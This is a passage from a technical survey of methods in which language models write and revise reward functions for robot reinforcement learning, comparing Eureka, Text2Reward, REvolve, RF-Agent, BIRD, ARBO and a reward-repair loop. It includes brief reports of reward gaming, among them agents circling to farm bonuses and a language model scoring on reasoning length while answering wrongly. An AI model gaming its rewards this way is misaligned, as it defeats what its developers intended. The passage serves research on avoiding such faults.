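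The other headline figure is that Eureka "outperforms" human experts on 83% of tasks. According to the body of the paper, Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with them on all 9 Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure includes ties. One tie is on TwoCatchUnderarm, in which each hand throws an object to the other at the same time. Sarukkai and colleagues report that neither Eureka's reward nor the reference reward achieved any success on it. Eureka therefore did strictly better on at most 23 tasks (79%), and probably fewer, since both rewards can easily reach the maximum on simple tasks.

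The success rates that Sarukkai and colleagues list for Eureka on the Dexterity tasks give a clearer picture of what it could do:

| Eureka's success rate | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 89–100% | 7 | Opening scissors (100%), pouring from a kettle (89%) |
| 50–70% | 6 | Lifting a pot (70%), removing a pen cap (57%) |
| 31–32% | 2 | Removing a bottle cap (32%) |
| 9–14% | 2 | Stacking blocks (14%), pushing two blocks (9%) |
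| 0% | 3 | Pressing switches, throwing two objects at once |

The average is 56%. Sarukkai and colleagues report 59% for their method, which they describe as 4% above Eureka and 13% above the reference rewards. Their table suggests these are percentage points, so the reference rewards averaged about 46% and Eureka beat them by about 10 points.

Confusing task descriptions may explain some of the failures. DoorOpenInward, the third task with no successes, is officially described as closing an open door, but its fitness function counts a success when the door handles are far apart. Sarukkai and colleagues changed the description to pulling the doors apart but still reached only 7% success, so the task is evidently hard as well.

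Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka on a MuJoCo humanoid, where the code presents the observations as a single list of 376 numbers with a comment explaining them. Eureka's reward produced a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward.

### Judging the comparison with people

The PPO settings favoured the reference rewards. The benchmarks' developers had tuned them to work well with their own rewards, and Ma and colleagues kept them for Eureka. Booth and colleagues had found that changing the learning rate could completely change how a set of rewards ranked, so keeping the settings could have seriously handicapped Eureka. Eureka's learning curves were also less smooth than those for the reference rewards, and Ma and colleagues suspect that the settings were the cause.

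Eureka's search gave it a larger advantage. Eureka ranked candidate rewards by the same fitness function that determined the final score, and it could try up to 400 per task. The benchmark developers supplied one reward for each task. They had probably tried others, since their code for the block-pushing task still contains several disabled reward terms. But they may not have been optimising the same measure, and they are unlikely to have trained hundreds of policies per task. The five fresh training runs at the end remove some of the luck from Eureka's score but not the benefit of the search. A fairer test would give an optimiser 400 runs to tune the weights of each reference reward.

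Optimising for the fitness function is reasonable when it measures what the engineer wants, as it mostly does when the task is to open a door. When it doesn't, a person can write the feedback to GPT-4 instead. But the results compare human-written rewards with GPT-4 plus a large search. GPT-4's first drafts were worse than the human-written rewards on average. Sarukkai and colleagues calculate that Eureka needed 48 training runs, or three rounds, to match the human-written rewards on the Dexterity tasks.

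The reference rewards were also fairly easy to beat. The one for pouring from a kettle produced a success rate of only 11%. Sarukkai and colleagues matched or beat the reference rewards on 17 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, using progress measures of fewer than 20 lines and four training runs per task.

Ma and colleagues also argue that Eureka's code is easier to read than the human code, and they print a human reward and a Eureka reward side by side for a block-pushing task. The human version is cluttered, while Eureka's is short and well commented. But the task involves two blocks, each with its own goal, and Eureka's reward contains only one object position, which it compares with both goals. This mistake is easy to spot because the code is readable.

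Eureka's rewards were mostly only weakly correlated with the reference rewards, so they were not just copies. Eureka could also improve on a human-written reward if it started from one.

### Why Language to Rewards did badly here

Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka with Language to Rewards. They wrote new templates for Language to Rewards and, where possible, built its available reward terms from parts of the reference rewards, which they saw as an advantage for it. Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but far worse on robots with many joints.

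Language to Rewards got 16 candidates in each of five runs, with no revision. It did worse than Eureka did after a single round of 16, so Eureka's larger budget does not explain the gap between them.

The published examples suggest better explanations. For the humanoid, GPT-4 set a target speed of 3.6 metres per second, as well as a target height and direction. The speed term is −|v − 3.6|, so the reward falls when the robot runs faster than the target, even though the task is to run as fast as possible. This reward had a normalised score of zero. For the kettle, GPT-4's reward favoured having both the kettle's spout and its handle close to the bucket's handle, but they cannot both be there at once. The policy succeeded 7% of the time. The reference reward reached only 11%, so having parts of that reward was not much of an advantage.

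Ma and colleagues also gave every term the same weight, instead of balancing the terms as Yu and colleagues had. The templates may have contained an error too. The appendix gives the Dexterity term for aligning two objects as the angle between them without a minus sign, which would reward *misalignment*, though this may be only a misprint.

The change from planning to reinforcement learning probably mattered too. Yu and colleagues had designed their rewards for a planner, whereas a policy has to discover the whole behaviour through trial and error and needs more intermediate guidance. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also replaced the planner with reinforcement learning, and found that Language to Rewards worked on only two of their tasks from ManiSkill2, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They attribute this to the lack of shaping and to the template's treatment of each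 object as a single point, which poorly describes objects such as office chairs. Both comparisons therefore show that these templates transfer badly to reinforcement learning, but provide little evidence of how well they work with a planner.

### Which parts of Eureka matter

Ma and colleagues removed the reward reflection and gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. For this test they averaged over the five searches instead of taking the best, so the result depends less on one lucky search.

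Ma and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could do as well by writing more first drafts instead of revising. A single round of 32 drafts produced worse rewards than two rounds of 16 on both benchmarks, so revision helped even with the same number of training runs. They call the evolutionary search "indispensable", which is a little strong because this test covers only the first two of five rounds. They did not compare the full search with a single round of 80 drafts.

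Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered performance, but Eureka still matched or beat the reference rewards on most of the Isaac tasks. The search can make up for many mediocre drafts as long as at least one runs. According to the first version of the paper, GPT-3.5 never wrote a working reward for the four-legged robot, and Ma and colleagues left this task out of the comparison.

### Pen spinning

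Eureka's best-known result is a simulated hand that spins a pen between its fingers. Ma and colleagues replaced the cube in Isaac Gym's object-turning task with a pen, left the physics unchanged, and then trained the hand in two stages.

In the first stage, the hand learned to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward that Eureka had found for this purpose. In the second, the same policy continued training with the same reward, but a fixed sequence of orientations replaced the random targets. Each time the pen came close enough to one, the next appeared. Reaching them all completed one spin, and the sequence started again. Training in stages of increasing difficulty like this is called *curriculum learning*.

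The finished policy spun the pen many times in a row. Without the second stage, the policy could not complete a single spin, and neither could a policy trained on the spinning sequence from the start with the same reward. A good reward is therefore sometimes not enough, because the agent also needs to learn easier versions of the task before harder ones. Here, people designed that curriculum and chose the sequence of orientations, while Eureka supplied the reward.

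Ma and colleagues describe pen spinning as a task that manual reward engineering could not previously solve. Their experiment doesn't test this claim, because all three policies they compared used Eureka's reward. A human-written reward might also have worked with the same curriculum.

### Text2Reward and self-refinement

Two other groups published similar ideas in September 2023, a month before Eureka. In Text2Reward, an expert describes the robot and its surroundings in a short set of Python classes, which list the objects and properties that a reward can use. GPT-4 writes free-form reward code from this description, a list of helper functions and the user's instruction. The system may also give it one example from a library of earlier instructions and working rewards. If the code crashes, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again. These retries cut the error rate from 10% to almost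 zero.

| | Language to Rewards | Text2Reward | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | A form and a set of reward terms | A compact description of the environment | The simulator's code and a fitness function |
| What GPT-4 writes | Settings for the reward terms | Free-form code | Free-form code |
| Candidates per round | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| What guides revision | A user watching the robot | A user watching videos | Fitness scores and reward reflection |

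Xie and colleagues tested Text2Reward on 17 manipulation tasks. On 13 of them, its rewards did about as well as the reference rewards or better, in both final success rate and speed of learning. As with Eureka, the settings of the learning algorithm favoured the reference rewards. Because Text2Reward did not use a fitness function to guide a search, its results are better evidence than Eureka's that GPT-4 can write a good reward at the first attempt. The expert's description of the environment made the job easier, though, and most of the tasks involve an arm with a simple gripper instead of two five-fingered hands.

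Text2Reward also taught simulated robots six new movements, including a backflip for a one-legged hopper. Xie and colleagues judged success themselves from videos and reported rates between 94% and 100%.

Examples in the prompt had mixed effects. Given one, GPT-4 tended to divide a task into stages, such as approaching, grasping and then lifting a cube, and to use conditions to reward each stage in turn. Without one, it tended to add all the reward terms together, which usually worked less well. But on a door-opening task, GPT-4 followed its example and left out any reward for the door's movement. *DrS*, a 2024 paper on learning rewards from related tasks, notes that Text2Reward depends on this library of examples and on access to the task's source code, although Xie and colleagues also got good results without the examples.

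When a reward fails, Text2Reward relies on a person to watch a video of the trained policy and describe what went wrong. In one task, stacking one cube on another, GPT-4 wrote the initial reward with an example, and two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. The improvement was smaller when GPT-4 started without an example, so feedback worked better on a reward that was already nearly right. Xie and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, but they worked only from the videos and learning curves, as an ordinary user would.

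Human feedback takes far fewer training runs than a search. In Text2Reward's simulators, which Xie and colleagues had not optimised for speed, training one policy for a ManiSkill2 task took between half an hour and 10 hours. At that rate, an 80-run Eureka search would take 40 to 800 hours of computing. But human feedback requires someone to watch the videos, and a person who sees only one policy per round can't tell whether a different reward draft would have worked better.

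In the other study from September 2023, *Self-Refined Large Language Model as Automated Reward Function Designer*, Song, Zhou and colleagues also revised one reward function at a time, but automated the feedback. They had a language model write an initial reward function, evaluated it, and asked the model to refine it based on the results. According to the *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the resulting rewards rivalled or surpassed manually designed ones. Eureka uses the same basic loop, but tries many candidates in each round and breaks its feedback down by reward component.

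Later researchers have mainly objected to how much human feedback or computation these methods need. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Text2Reward and Eureka both treat a task as a whole, which leads to complicated rewards that take either human feedback or an extensive search to get right. It proposes dividing the task into short subtasks. *RF-Agent* (2026) also treats the task as a whole but searches more efficiently. It acknowledges that it still has to train policies repeatedly.

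## Choosing a search method for a fixed number of training runs

A language model writes a reward function in seconds, but testing it takes a training run. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026), runs averaged about an hour for tasks with a pair of simulated hands. In BIRD, the benchmark from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 40 runs with a simulated humanoid took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Search methods differ in how they use these runs at five stages.

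| Stage | What has to be decided | Eureka's choice | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | What the model reads before it writes | The latest winner and its reflection | A longer history, including failures |
| Screen | Which candidates get a training run | Every candidate that runs without an error | Only those that pass a cheap test |
| Train | How to divide the training | A full run for each, from scratch | More training for promising candidates |
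| Evaluate | What counts as a good policy | A fitness function that people supply | A measure or judgement from a model |
| Select | What the next round builds on | The best candidate of the round | Several candidates |

### Screening candidates before training

CARD, a system from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, writes one reward at a time and tries to avoid training on bad ones. The first reward always gets a training run, and CARD stores successful and failed trajectories from it. It then calculates what each revised reward would have paid for those trajectories. A good reward should pay every success more than any failure, measured as an average per step:

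(1/T) · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here T is the length of the trajectory. In practice, CARD accepts a reward that gets 80% of the comparisons right. If a reward fails, GPT-4 receives the comparison and writes another reward without a training run.

With two revisions, CARD needs at most three training runs per task. It used about 14,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. Sun and colleagues found that CARD matched or beat Eureka, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards on 12 manipulation tasks.

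A sparse reward passes the test perfectly, since it is given only for success, but a policy may learn nothing from it. The test also needs at least one stored success, which a hard task may not provide. When episodes end on success, the formula can also pass a useless reward. For example, if γ is 0.99 and the reward is 1 at every step, the discounted reward averages 0.79 per step over a 50-step success and 0.20 over a 500-step failure. Leaving out the discount would fix this.

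Screening may also matter less as models improve. BIRD tried a simpler check, which required each reward function to score an expert demonstration higher than random behaviour. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, all written by Claude Opus 5.

A search can also save computation by not giving every candidate reward a full training run. *ORSO* (2024) first writes a set of rewards, then trains their policies in short turns. After each turn, it scores the policy on the real task and updates its estimate of how promising that reward is. It uses these estimates to choose which policy to train next. This method could neglect a reward whose policy improves slowly at first but performs well in the end.

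### Keeping more than one candidate

Eureka builds each round on a single winning reward function. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) objected that this discards useful ideas and can get the search stuck early. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions, divided into groups called islands that evolve mostly separately. To make a new reward, it picks parents from one island, favouring those with high scores. GPT-4 then either changes one component of a single parent or combines the best components of two. The new reward joins the island if the policy trained with it scores at least as well as the island's average. Occasionally a reward moves to another island.

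REvolve can also use human judgements as the fitness function. In each generation, ten evaluators each watched 20 pairs of videos, chose the better behaviour and ticked boxes for what they liked or disliked. The Elo system used to rate chess players turned their choices into scores. On a simulated driving task, new evaluators rated REvolve's best policy at 1575, just below a human driver at 1586. Eureka reached 1499 with the same kind of human feedback. By the standard Elo formula, evaluators would prefer REvolve's policy to Eureka's in about 61% of comparisons. Hazra and colleagues ran each search only twice, because one generation of 16 driving policies took 50 hours on 16 processors.

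RF-Agent arranges the rewards in a tree, where each reward descends from the one it revises. To decide which branch to extend, it gives each reward a value:

(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ · (√(2 log(N_parent + 1) / N) + v)

Q reflects the scores of the reward and its descendants, and N counts how often the search has visited that reward. The square root is large for branches the search has rarely visited. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy, which helps when early scores are all near zero. The weight λ shrinks over time, so the search explores first and concentrates on the best branches later.

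The model then extends the chosen branch by changing the reward's structure, changing its numbers, borrowing from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reasoning about the sequence of revisions that led to the current one, or writing a deliberately different one.

*RF-Agent* compares the three methods on seven Isaac Gym tasks with 80 candidates each. With GPT-4o, the average human-normalised score was 2.68 for RF-Agent, 2.03 for REvolve and 2.00 for Eureka. Most of RF-Agent's lead comes from the cabinet-opening task, where a weak reference reward inflates the normalised scores. The published results allow a recalculation without that task:

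| Model | Eureka | RF-Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 1.19 | 1.34 | 0.15 |

RF-Agent is still ahead, but the gap is much smaller with the better model. A sophisticated search seems to compensate partly for weak drafts.

### Searching without a fitness function

All these methods need a score to rank candidates. The BIRD paper calls a method *supervised* if it uses the benchmark's score during the search and *unsupervised* if it doesn't. Unsupervised methods suit tasks where nobody has written a fitness function, but they need another way to score candidates. The Reward Design Agent (RDA), for example, has a vision-language model rate images of the trained policy.

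*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which starts from a plain description of the robot and the task, without the simulator's code. The language model itself proposes a way to measure success, turns it into a program and writes a rule for ranking candidate reward functions. LEARN-Opt repeats this to get three independent analysers, which vote on the best reward function in each round.

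Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks. Each run had five rounds of eight candidate rewards and used GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model. On every task, each system's average run produced a reward that trained worse policies than the simulator's original reward. The best of the ten runs usually beat the original. On the Ant task, where a four-legged robot must run as fast as possible, the original reward gave a speed of 7.04, while LEARN-Opt's rewards gave 5.30 on average and 8.07 in the best run.

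Those ten runs required 400 training runs per task, and Cardenoso and Caarls used human-written metrics to identify the best of the ten. A user without such a metric would have to trust the model's own measures for this choice too. Using the human-written metrics as the fitness function during the search made a single search much more dependable. LEARN-Opt's average on the Ant task rose to 7.01, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41.

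### Six methods under the same budget

These papers used different models, simulators and budgets, so their results are hard to compare. BIRD, released in October 2026 by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, puts 14 methods into one framework. Each method is a short configuration file that records its choice at each stage, and methods that make the same choice share code.

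BIRD's developers compared six of the methods: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, CARD, RDA and R\*, which extends Eureka by swapping components between rewards and refitting their numbers. The 21 tasks came from four suites:

- Meta-World MT10 has ten tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer.
- Gym MuJoCo has five classic control tasks, such as hopping and swimming.
- Assistax has four tasks in which a robot helps a person, for example by scratching an itch.
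- HumanoidBench contributes two tasks, walking and crawling.

Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight candidates, except CARD, which trained four. Most policies trained for a million steps, but those on Assistax trained for 20 million. The developers repeated each search ten times on the first two suites and five times on the others. They used a modest learning algorithm on Meta-World and MuJoCo because a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward.

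REvolve did best on three suites and came second to RDA on HumanoidBench. Among the other methods, none consistently beat another by a clear margin. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than one would expect with a tenth of the budget.

REvolve's population may not be the reason it won. REvolve also gave the model a compact description of the environment, while Eureka, RF-Agent, R\* and RDA supplied the full source code. The benchmark's version of REvolve had three islands instead of the original 13, and used automatic scores instead of human ones.

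### The four choices that clearly helped

The developers then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied. They used nine tasks and five repeats. Four choices clearly improved the results:

- **Keeping the best checkpoint.** A policy can get worse late in training. BIRD pauses each run at up to 20 points, and this choice evaluates the saved policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final one. It takes no extra training and no fitness function.
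- **Summarising the feedback.** The model receives a summary of how the policy did instead of the detailed results.
- **Ranking by task success.** The search picks the reward whose policy most often completes the task. This works partly because, on Meta-World, success is also the final score.
- **Showing four turns of history.** The model sees the last four turns of the conversation when it writes the next reward. Eureka normally shows it only the last round.

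Many plausible ideas had no clear effect, including tips on writing rewards, starting from the best earlier policy, keeping 16 survivors and using two islands. Feedback on each component of the reward also made no clear difference, although Eureka with GPT-4 had done much worse without its version of this feedback, called reward reflection. A stronger model may need less help. Nine tasks are too few to rule out small benefits, and a change that has no effect alone could still help when combined with others.

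### Combining simple choices: ERA-U and ERA-S

The developers next built a method by trial and error. They started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on the four Meta-World tasks that existing methods had not already solved. The result, ERA-U, is unsupervised and adds five things to RDA:

1. The model describes its design idea before writing the code, as in RF-Agent.
2. The search keeps each policy's best checkpoint under its own reward.
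3. The vision-language model gives a continuous score.
4. It sees data on the robot's state as well as images.
5. A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

ERA-U also starts each policy from the best one so far, as RDA does. ERA-S, the supervised version, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward or, on Meta-World, by task success.

On the four development tasks, ERA-U's success rate was 21 percentage points above RDA's. The previous configuration had led RDA by only one point. The final step added the checkpoint rule, turned off early stopping, and roughly tripled the amount of training, so the larger lead can't be attributed to the checkpoint rule alone.

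Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second. Excluding every task used during development did not change either rank. The ranking compares each run of one method with each run of another and counts wins, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA. ERA-U's lead over REvolve is less certain, since *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also describes ERA-U as ranking above every supervised method except REvolve.

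No method was best on every task. All of them got the maximum score on one balancing task. On the other 20, ERA-S had the highest average on nine, ERA-U on three, and the two tied on one. RDA, REvolve and RF-Agent each led on two, and Eureka on one. The developers present ERA-S and ERA-U as evidence that simple choices can work well, and expect further search to beat them. They also found that high scores on some tasks came from unnatural behaviour.

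### Why extra rounds add less

In BIRD's comparison, later rounds improved the results less than early ones. The developers' likely explanation is that most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly change the weights. For the drawer, such a reward might be

R = w₁ · (closeness to the handle) + w₂ · (distance the drawer has opened).

Doubling both weights leaves the best policy unchanged, so only their ratio matters, and a few rounds may be enough to find a good ratio. But if the reward lacks a term for reaching the handle, changing the weights won't add one, and the model has to change the structure of the reward. This is why RF-Agent has separate actions for changing structure and changing numbers.

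If only the weights in the reward function need tuning, a numerical optimiser could do it. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from earlier scores which values to try next. The paper tunes each term separately, which makes the search simpler but risks missing the balance between terms.

The developers also measured how far each round's best reward was from the human-written reference reward, ignoring harmless shaping. Over five rounds on Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. They cite this as further evidence that the revisions are small, but it is weak evidence because a reward could change a lot while staying equally far from the reference. The result does show that the search can improve policies without rediscovering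 the reference reward.

Even if the model learned nothing from feedback, trying more candidates would raise the best score by chance, but with diminishing returns. If candidates' scores followed a bell curve, the best of eight would average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 40 would average 2.2, and the best of 80 would average 2.4.

BIRD also compared a single large round with repeated revision, using Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks. One round of 80 candidate reward functions did about as well as ten rounds of eight. Gradually raising or lowering the number of candidates per round also made little difference. With only 16 candidates, the choice again had no effect on seven tasks, but a single round did worst on three of the harder ones. Repeated revision therefore seems to matter most when the task is hard and training runs are scarce.

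More revision can do harm. Sun and colleagues found that a third revision helped CARD on two difficult tasks but considerably reduced its success on two others, perhaps because GPT-4 was changing rewards that already worked.

### Letting an agent choose the next step

Li, Tan and Wang argue that fixed search rules waste information from earlier runs. They examined a tree search similar to RF-Agent's on seven two-handed tasks. Of its 684 candidate reward functions, 77% neither improved on the best one so far nor appeared in a later prompt.

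Most candidates in any search will fail to beat all the earlier ones. If 98 candidates, the average per task here, came in random order of quality, only about five would do so. More importantly, most of the failures were never shown to the model again, so it could not learn from them.

An alternative, ARBO (September 2026), gives a language model a folder containing every reward tried so far, with its score, the training curve of each component and any error messages. The model works as an agent, searching and reading the files and running commands to analyse the results. It then writes new candidate rewards, choosing how many up to a limit, and keeps notes on what may have gone wrong and what to try next. It can't edit the official results or start training runs itself.

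Under the one rule that remains fixed, the agent must try different designs for the first five rounds and then refine the best one. After 20 refinement rounds without progress, it must try new designs again for up to five rounds.

Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five scripted methods, using the same model and the same number of candidates. On ten two-handed tasks, the average success rates were:

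| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| ARBO | 91.8% |
| Eureka | 79.2% |
| ShinkaEvolve, a general program-evolution system | 74.1% |
| RF-Agent | 70.7% |
| REvolve | 65.5% |
| R\* | 64.0% |

ARBO's reported gain of 29.9% is relative to the five other methods' average of 70.7%. That is a lead of 21 percentage points, and ARBO leads Eureka by about 13. Two tasks, placing an object and stacking blocks, account for more than half of the lead over Eureka. After 64 candidates, ARBO had already passed the final scores of all five other methods.

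ARBO's advantage was even larger in running a simulated power grid, where a policy gets little feedback until a blackout. It did slightly worse than the average of the others on traffic signals, where feedback comes at every step.

ARBO's agent benefited more from access to past results than from its notes. Two of the five language models tested did poorly in ARBO, so it needs a capable one. ARBO also read about 177,000 tokens per candidate, 45 times as many as Eureka. The extra reading can be worthwhile when each candidate takes an hour to train, but not when training takes a few minutes.

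### Why the two studies point in different directions

BIRD's results favour simple methods, while ARBO's favour giving the model more freedom and information. The tests differ in several ways:

| | BIRD's comparison | ARBO's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per search | 40 (4 for CARD) | 128, or 72 for walking robots |
| Searches per method and task | 5 or 10 | 1 |
| Model | Claude Opus 5 | MiniMax-M2.7 |
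| Tasks | 21, many of them easy for every method | 19, including two-handed manipulation and a power grid |

How much a better search method helps probably depends most on the tasks. It can't help much when every method already succeeds, as on six of BIRD's ten Meta-World tasks. Two-handed tasks leave more room for improvement, and more training runs give an agent more failures to learn from. The language model may matter too, since RF-Agent's advantage was much smaller with a stronger one.

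ARBO's results are also more susceptible to chance, because it ran each method's search only once per task. Cardenoso and Caarls found that results varied widely between repeated searches. The scripted methods ranked differently in the two studies. REvolve was the strongest of them in BIRD but fourth of five on ARBO's two-handed tasks.

Both studies support showing the model more than the latest winner. BIRD's results are also a reason to doubt elaborate selection rules. They are not evidence against ARBO, because BIRD tested only scripted ways of providing the history, and none of its 30 choices let the model explore the records itself.

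### What to do with about 40 runs

The first priority is a reliable fitness function, even a simple success test, because every later choice depends on it. If nobody can write one, ERA-U's approach is the best-tested substitute in BIRD, provided the judge has access to the quantities that define success, such as speed or force. The next priority is a strong model to write the rewards, which costs little compared with the training and reduces the need for a clever search.

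Five rounds of eight candidate rewards is a sensible default. A new reward should replace the current best only if it scores higher. The model should get a short summary of the results and the last four turns of the conversation. Each training run should save checkpoints so that a good policy can still be found if performance collapses late in the run. Before training, checking that the code runs and returns sensible numbers is enough. If the first round solves the task, the search can stop.

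If two rounds pass without progress, the engineer should ask for a reward with different terms instead of new weights. Every reward, score and training curve is worth keeping from the start, including the failures, because an agent can then read them all. These records are most likely to help on a hard task with long training runs.

An engineer who only wants a working policy can use all 40 runs for the search and keep the best policy it finds. One who wants a reward to reuse should stop after four rounds and use the remaining eight runs to train policies on the top two rewards, four times each with new random seeds, because a reward that won on a single run may have won by luck.

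## Finding out why a generated reward does not teach the task

Sometimes a search ends with every candidate reward scoring close to zero. An engineer can't tell from the score alone whether to repair the reward, ask for a new one or train for longer.

Wang and colleagues treat a generated reward's failure to teach the task as a debugging problem. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write rewards for PPO agents in 13 environments. Nine come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds where the agent sees only the squares near it and earns a reward only for finishing. The other four are MuJoCo simulations, two of an arm reaching for a target and two of a body that runs or hops. Most results are averages over ten seeds, with a new reward written for each seed. For MiniGrid, they report the success rate over the last 100 training episodes.

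### What each failure looks like in the training record

One of the most damaging faults was *reward flooding*, in which a small bonus that the agent can collect at every step adds up until it far outweighs the reward for finishing the task. In the training record, reward is high while success is low. Wang and colleagues' program raises a warning when the average reward per episode is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%.

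The same thing can happen outside robotics. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model that earned 3 points for keeping its reasoning between 100 and 400 characters, even if its answer was wrong. After training, it answered 9.4% of the problems correctly.

Bonuses can also be too small to guide the agent. Reward and success then both stay near zero, and the program warns when both are below 0.1. Wang and colleagues rarely saw this and found it hard to tell from a failure of the learning algorithm.

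Haiku also made mistakes about the environment's interface. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. Haiku sometimes treated these numbers as directions of travel, or used data fields that the environment doesn't provide. These mistakes can't be identified from the reward values alone. A bonus that depends on a missing field may never be added, which looks like weak shaping, while a bonus for the wrong action can look like flooding. Someone has to read the code or run a checker that rejects unknown fields and action numbers. Even a checker would miss a reward that treats turning left as moving left, because 0 is a valid action. When Wang and colleagues gave Haiku a full description of the interface, all its first and final rewards passed the checks, so a better prompt prevents many of these errors.

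### Adding up a flood

In the task DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. According to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, finishing pays

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit),

which is never more than 1. One of Haiku's rewards added 0.02 for every forward action. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

Fifty forward actions earn as much as the maximum reward for finishing the task. MiniGrid's default limit for this grid is 10 × 8² = 640 steps, so the agent has time for many more forward actions than that. The table compares a hypothetical 40-step solution with an agent that alternates between stepping forward and turning until time runs out.

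| | Finish in 40 steps | Walk in circles |
|---|---|---|
| Forward actions | 25 | 320 |
| Forward bonuses | 0.50 | 6.40 |
| Reward for finishing | 0.94 | 0 |
| Total | 1.44 | 6.40 |
| Total discounted at γ = 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

The training record contains the undiscounted total, and 6.40 is far above the 0.5 that triggers the warning. Discounting makes the two policies' returns almost equal, because most of the reward for circling comes late. But the agent earns forward bonuses from its first few steps and almost never reaches the green square by chance. Without any shaping, its success rate was only 2.3% after 3,000 episodes. It can therefore settle into circling before it learns that finishing earns a reward.

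Cutting the bonus to 0.002 would reduce the total for circling to 0.64, less than the reward for finishing. That would remove the incentive to circle, but the agent would still get the bonus for walking in any direction, so the bonus would do little to help it find the key.

### The repair loop

Wang and colleagues' loop begins with a short trial, or *probe*, in which an agent trains for 500 episodes under Haiku's first reward. If the agent succeeds less than 95% of the time, the program sends Haiku the reward's code, the success rate, the average reward, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, which begins with an instruction not to add per-step bonuses. Haiku then revises the reward. After at most three probes, an agent trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes under the final version. Unlike Eureka's reward reflection, this feedback includes a suspected fault.

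In one DoorKey-8×8 run, Haiku's first reward paid 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. The holding bonus encourages stalling, like the bonus for gripping the drawer handle. The probe reached 29% success. Haiku replaced the holding bonus with a reward for getting further to the right than before, and success rose to 67%. It then raised the one-time bonuses and added more rewards for exploring, which brought success to 78%. The final version dropped the exploration bonuses and penalised the agent for staying in place for more than 60 steps. Full training with this version reached 99% success.

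Under the published thresholds, no warning could have prompted the first repair. The 29% success rate was too high to trigger the flooding warning, and a third warning, for stalled progress, is active only after 1,000 episodes. Haiku must therefore have found the fault from the fixed list, the scores and the code.

### What produces the improvement

The loop adds training time, repeated attempts, a list of mistakes and specific warnings at once. Wang and colleagues ran controls to separate their effects on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where the agent must find a key and then pick up an object behind a locked door.

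| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| No shaping, 4,500 episodes | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| One draft | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One draft, 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Revision with scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision with scores and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Best of three drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Full repair loop | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Extra training explains little of the gain on DoorKey-8×8. Telling Haiku that the results are poor and asking for a better reward is not enough either. On KeyCorridor, doing this gave worse results than keeping the first draft.

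The fixed list recovers most of the difference. The specific warnings add 10 points on DoorKey-8×8, but nearly all of that comes from one seed. With only the fixed list, that seed reached 1% success, while the other nine averaged 97.2%, about the same as the full loop. The warnings may explain why the seed reached 100% with the full loop, or Haiku may have happened to write a better revision. The 16-point difference on KeyCorridor is also too uncertain to attribute to the warnings.

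The prompt for a single draft also did not contain the list of mistakes, so putting the same advice in that prompt might have produced part of the gain from revision. Wang and colleagues tested this with a fuller prompt, used for both the first draft and its revisions, and with two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | DoorKey-8×8, first draft | DoorKey-8×8, revised | KeyCorridor, first draft | KeyCorridor, revised |
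|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

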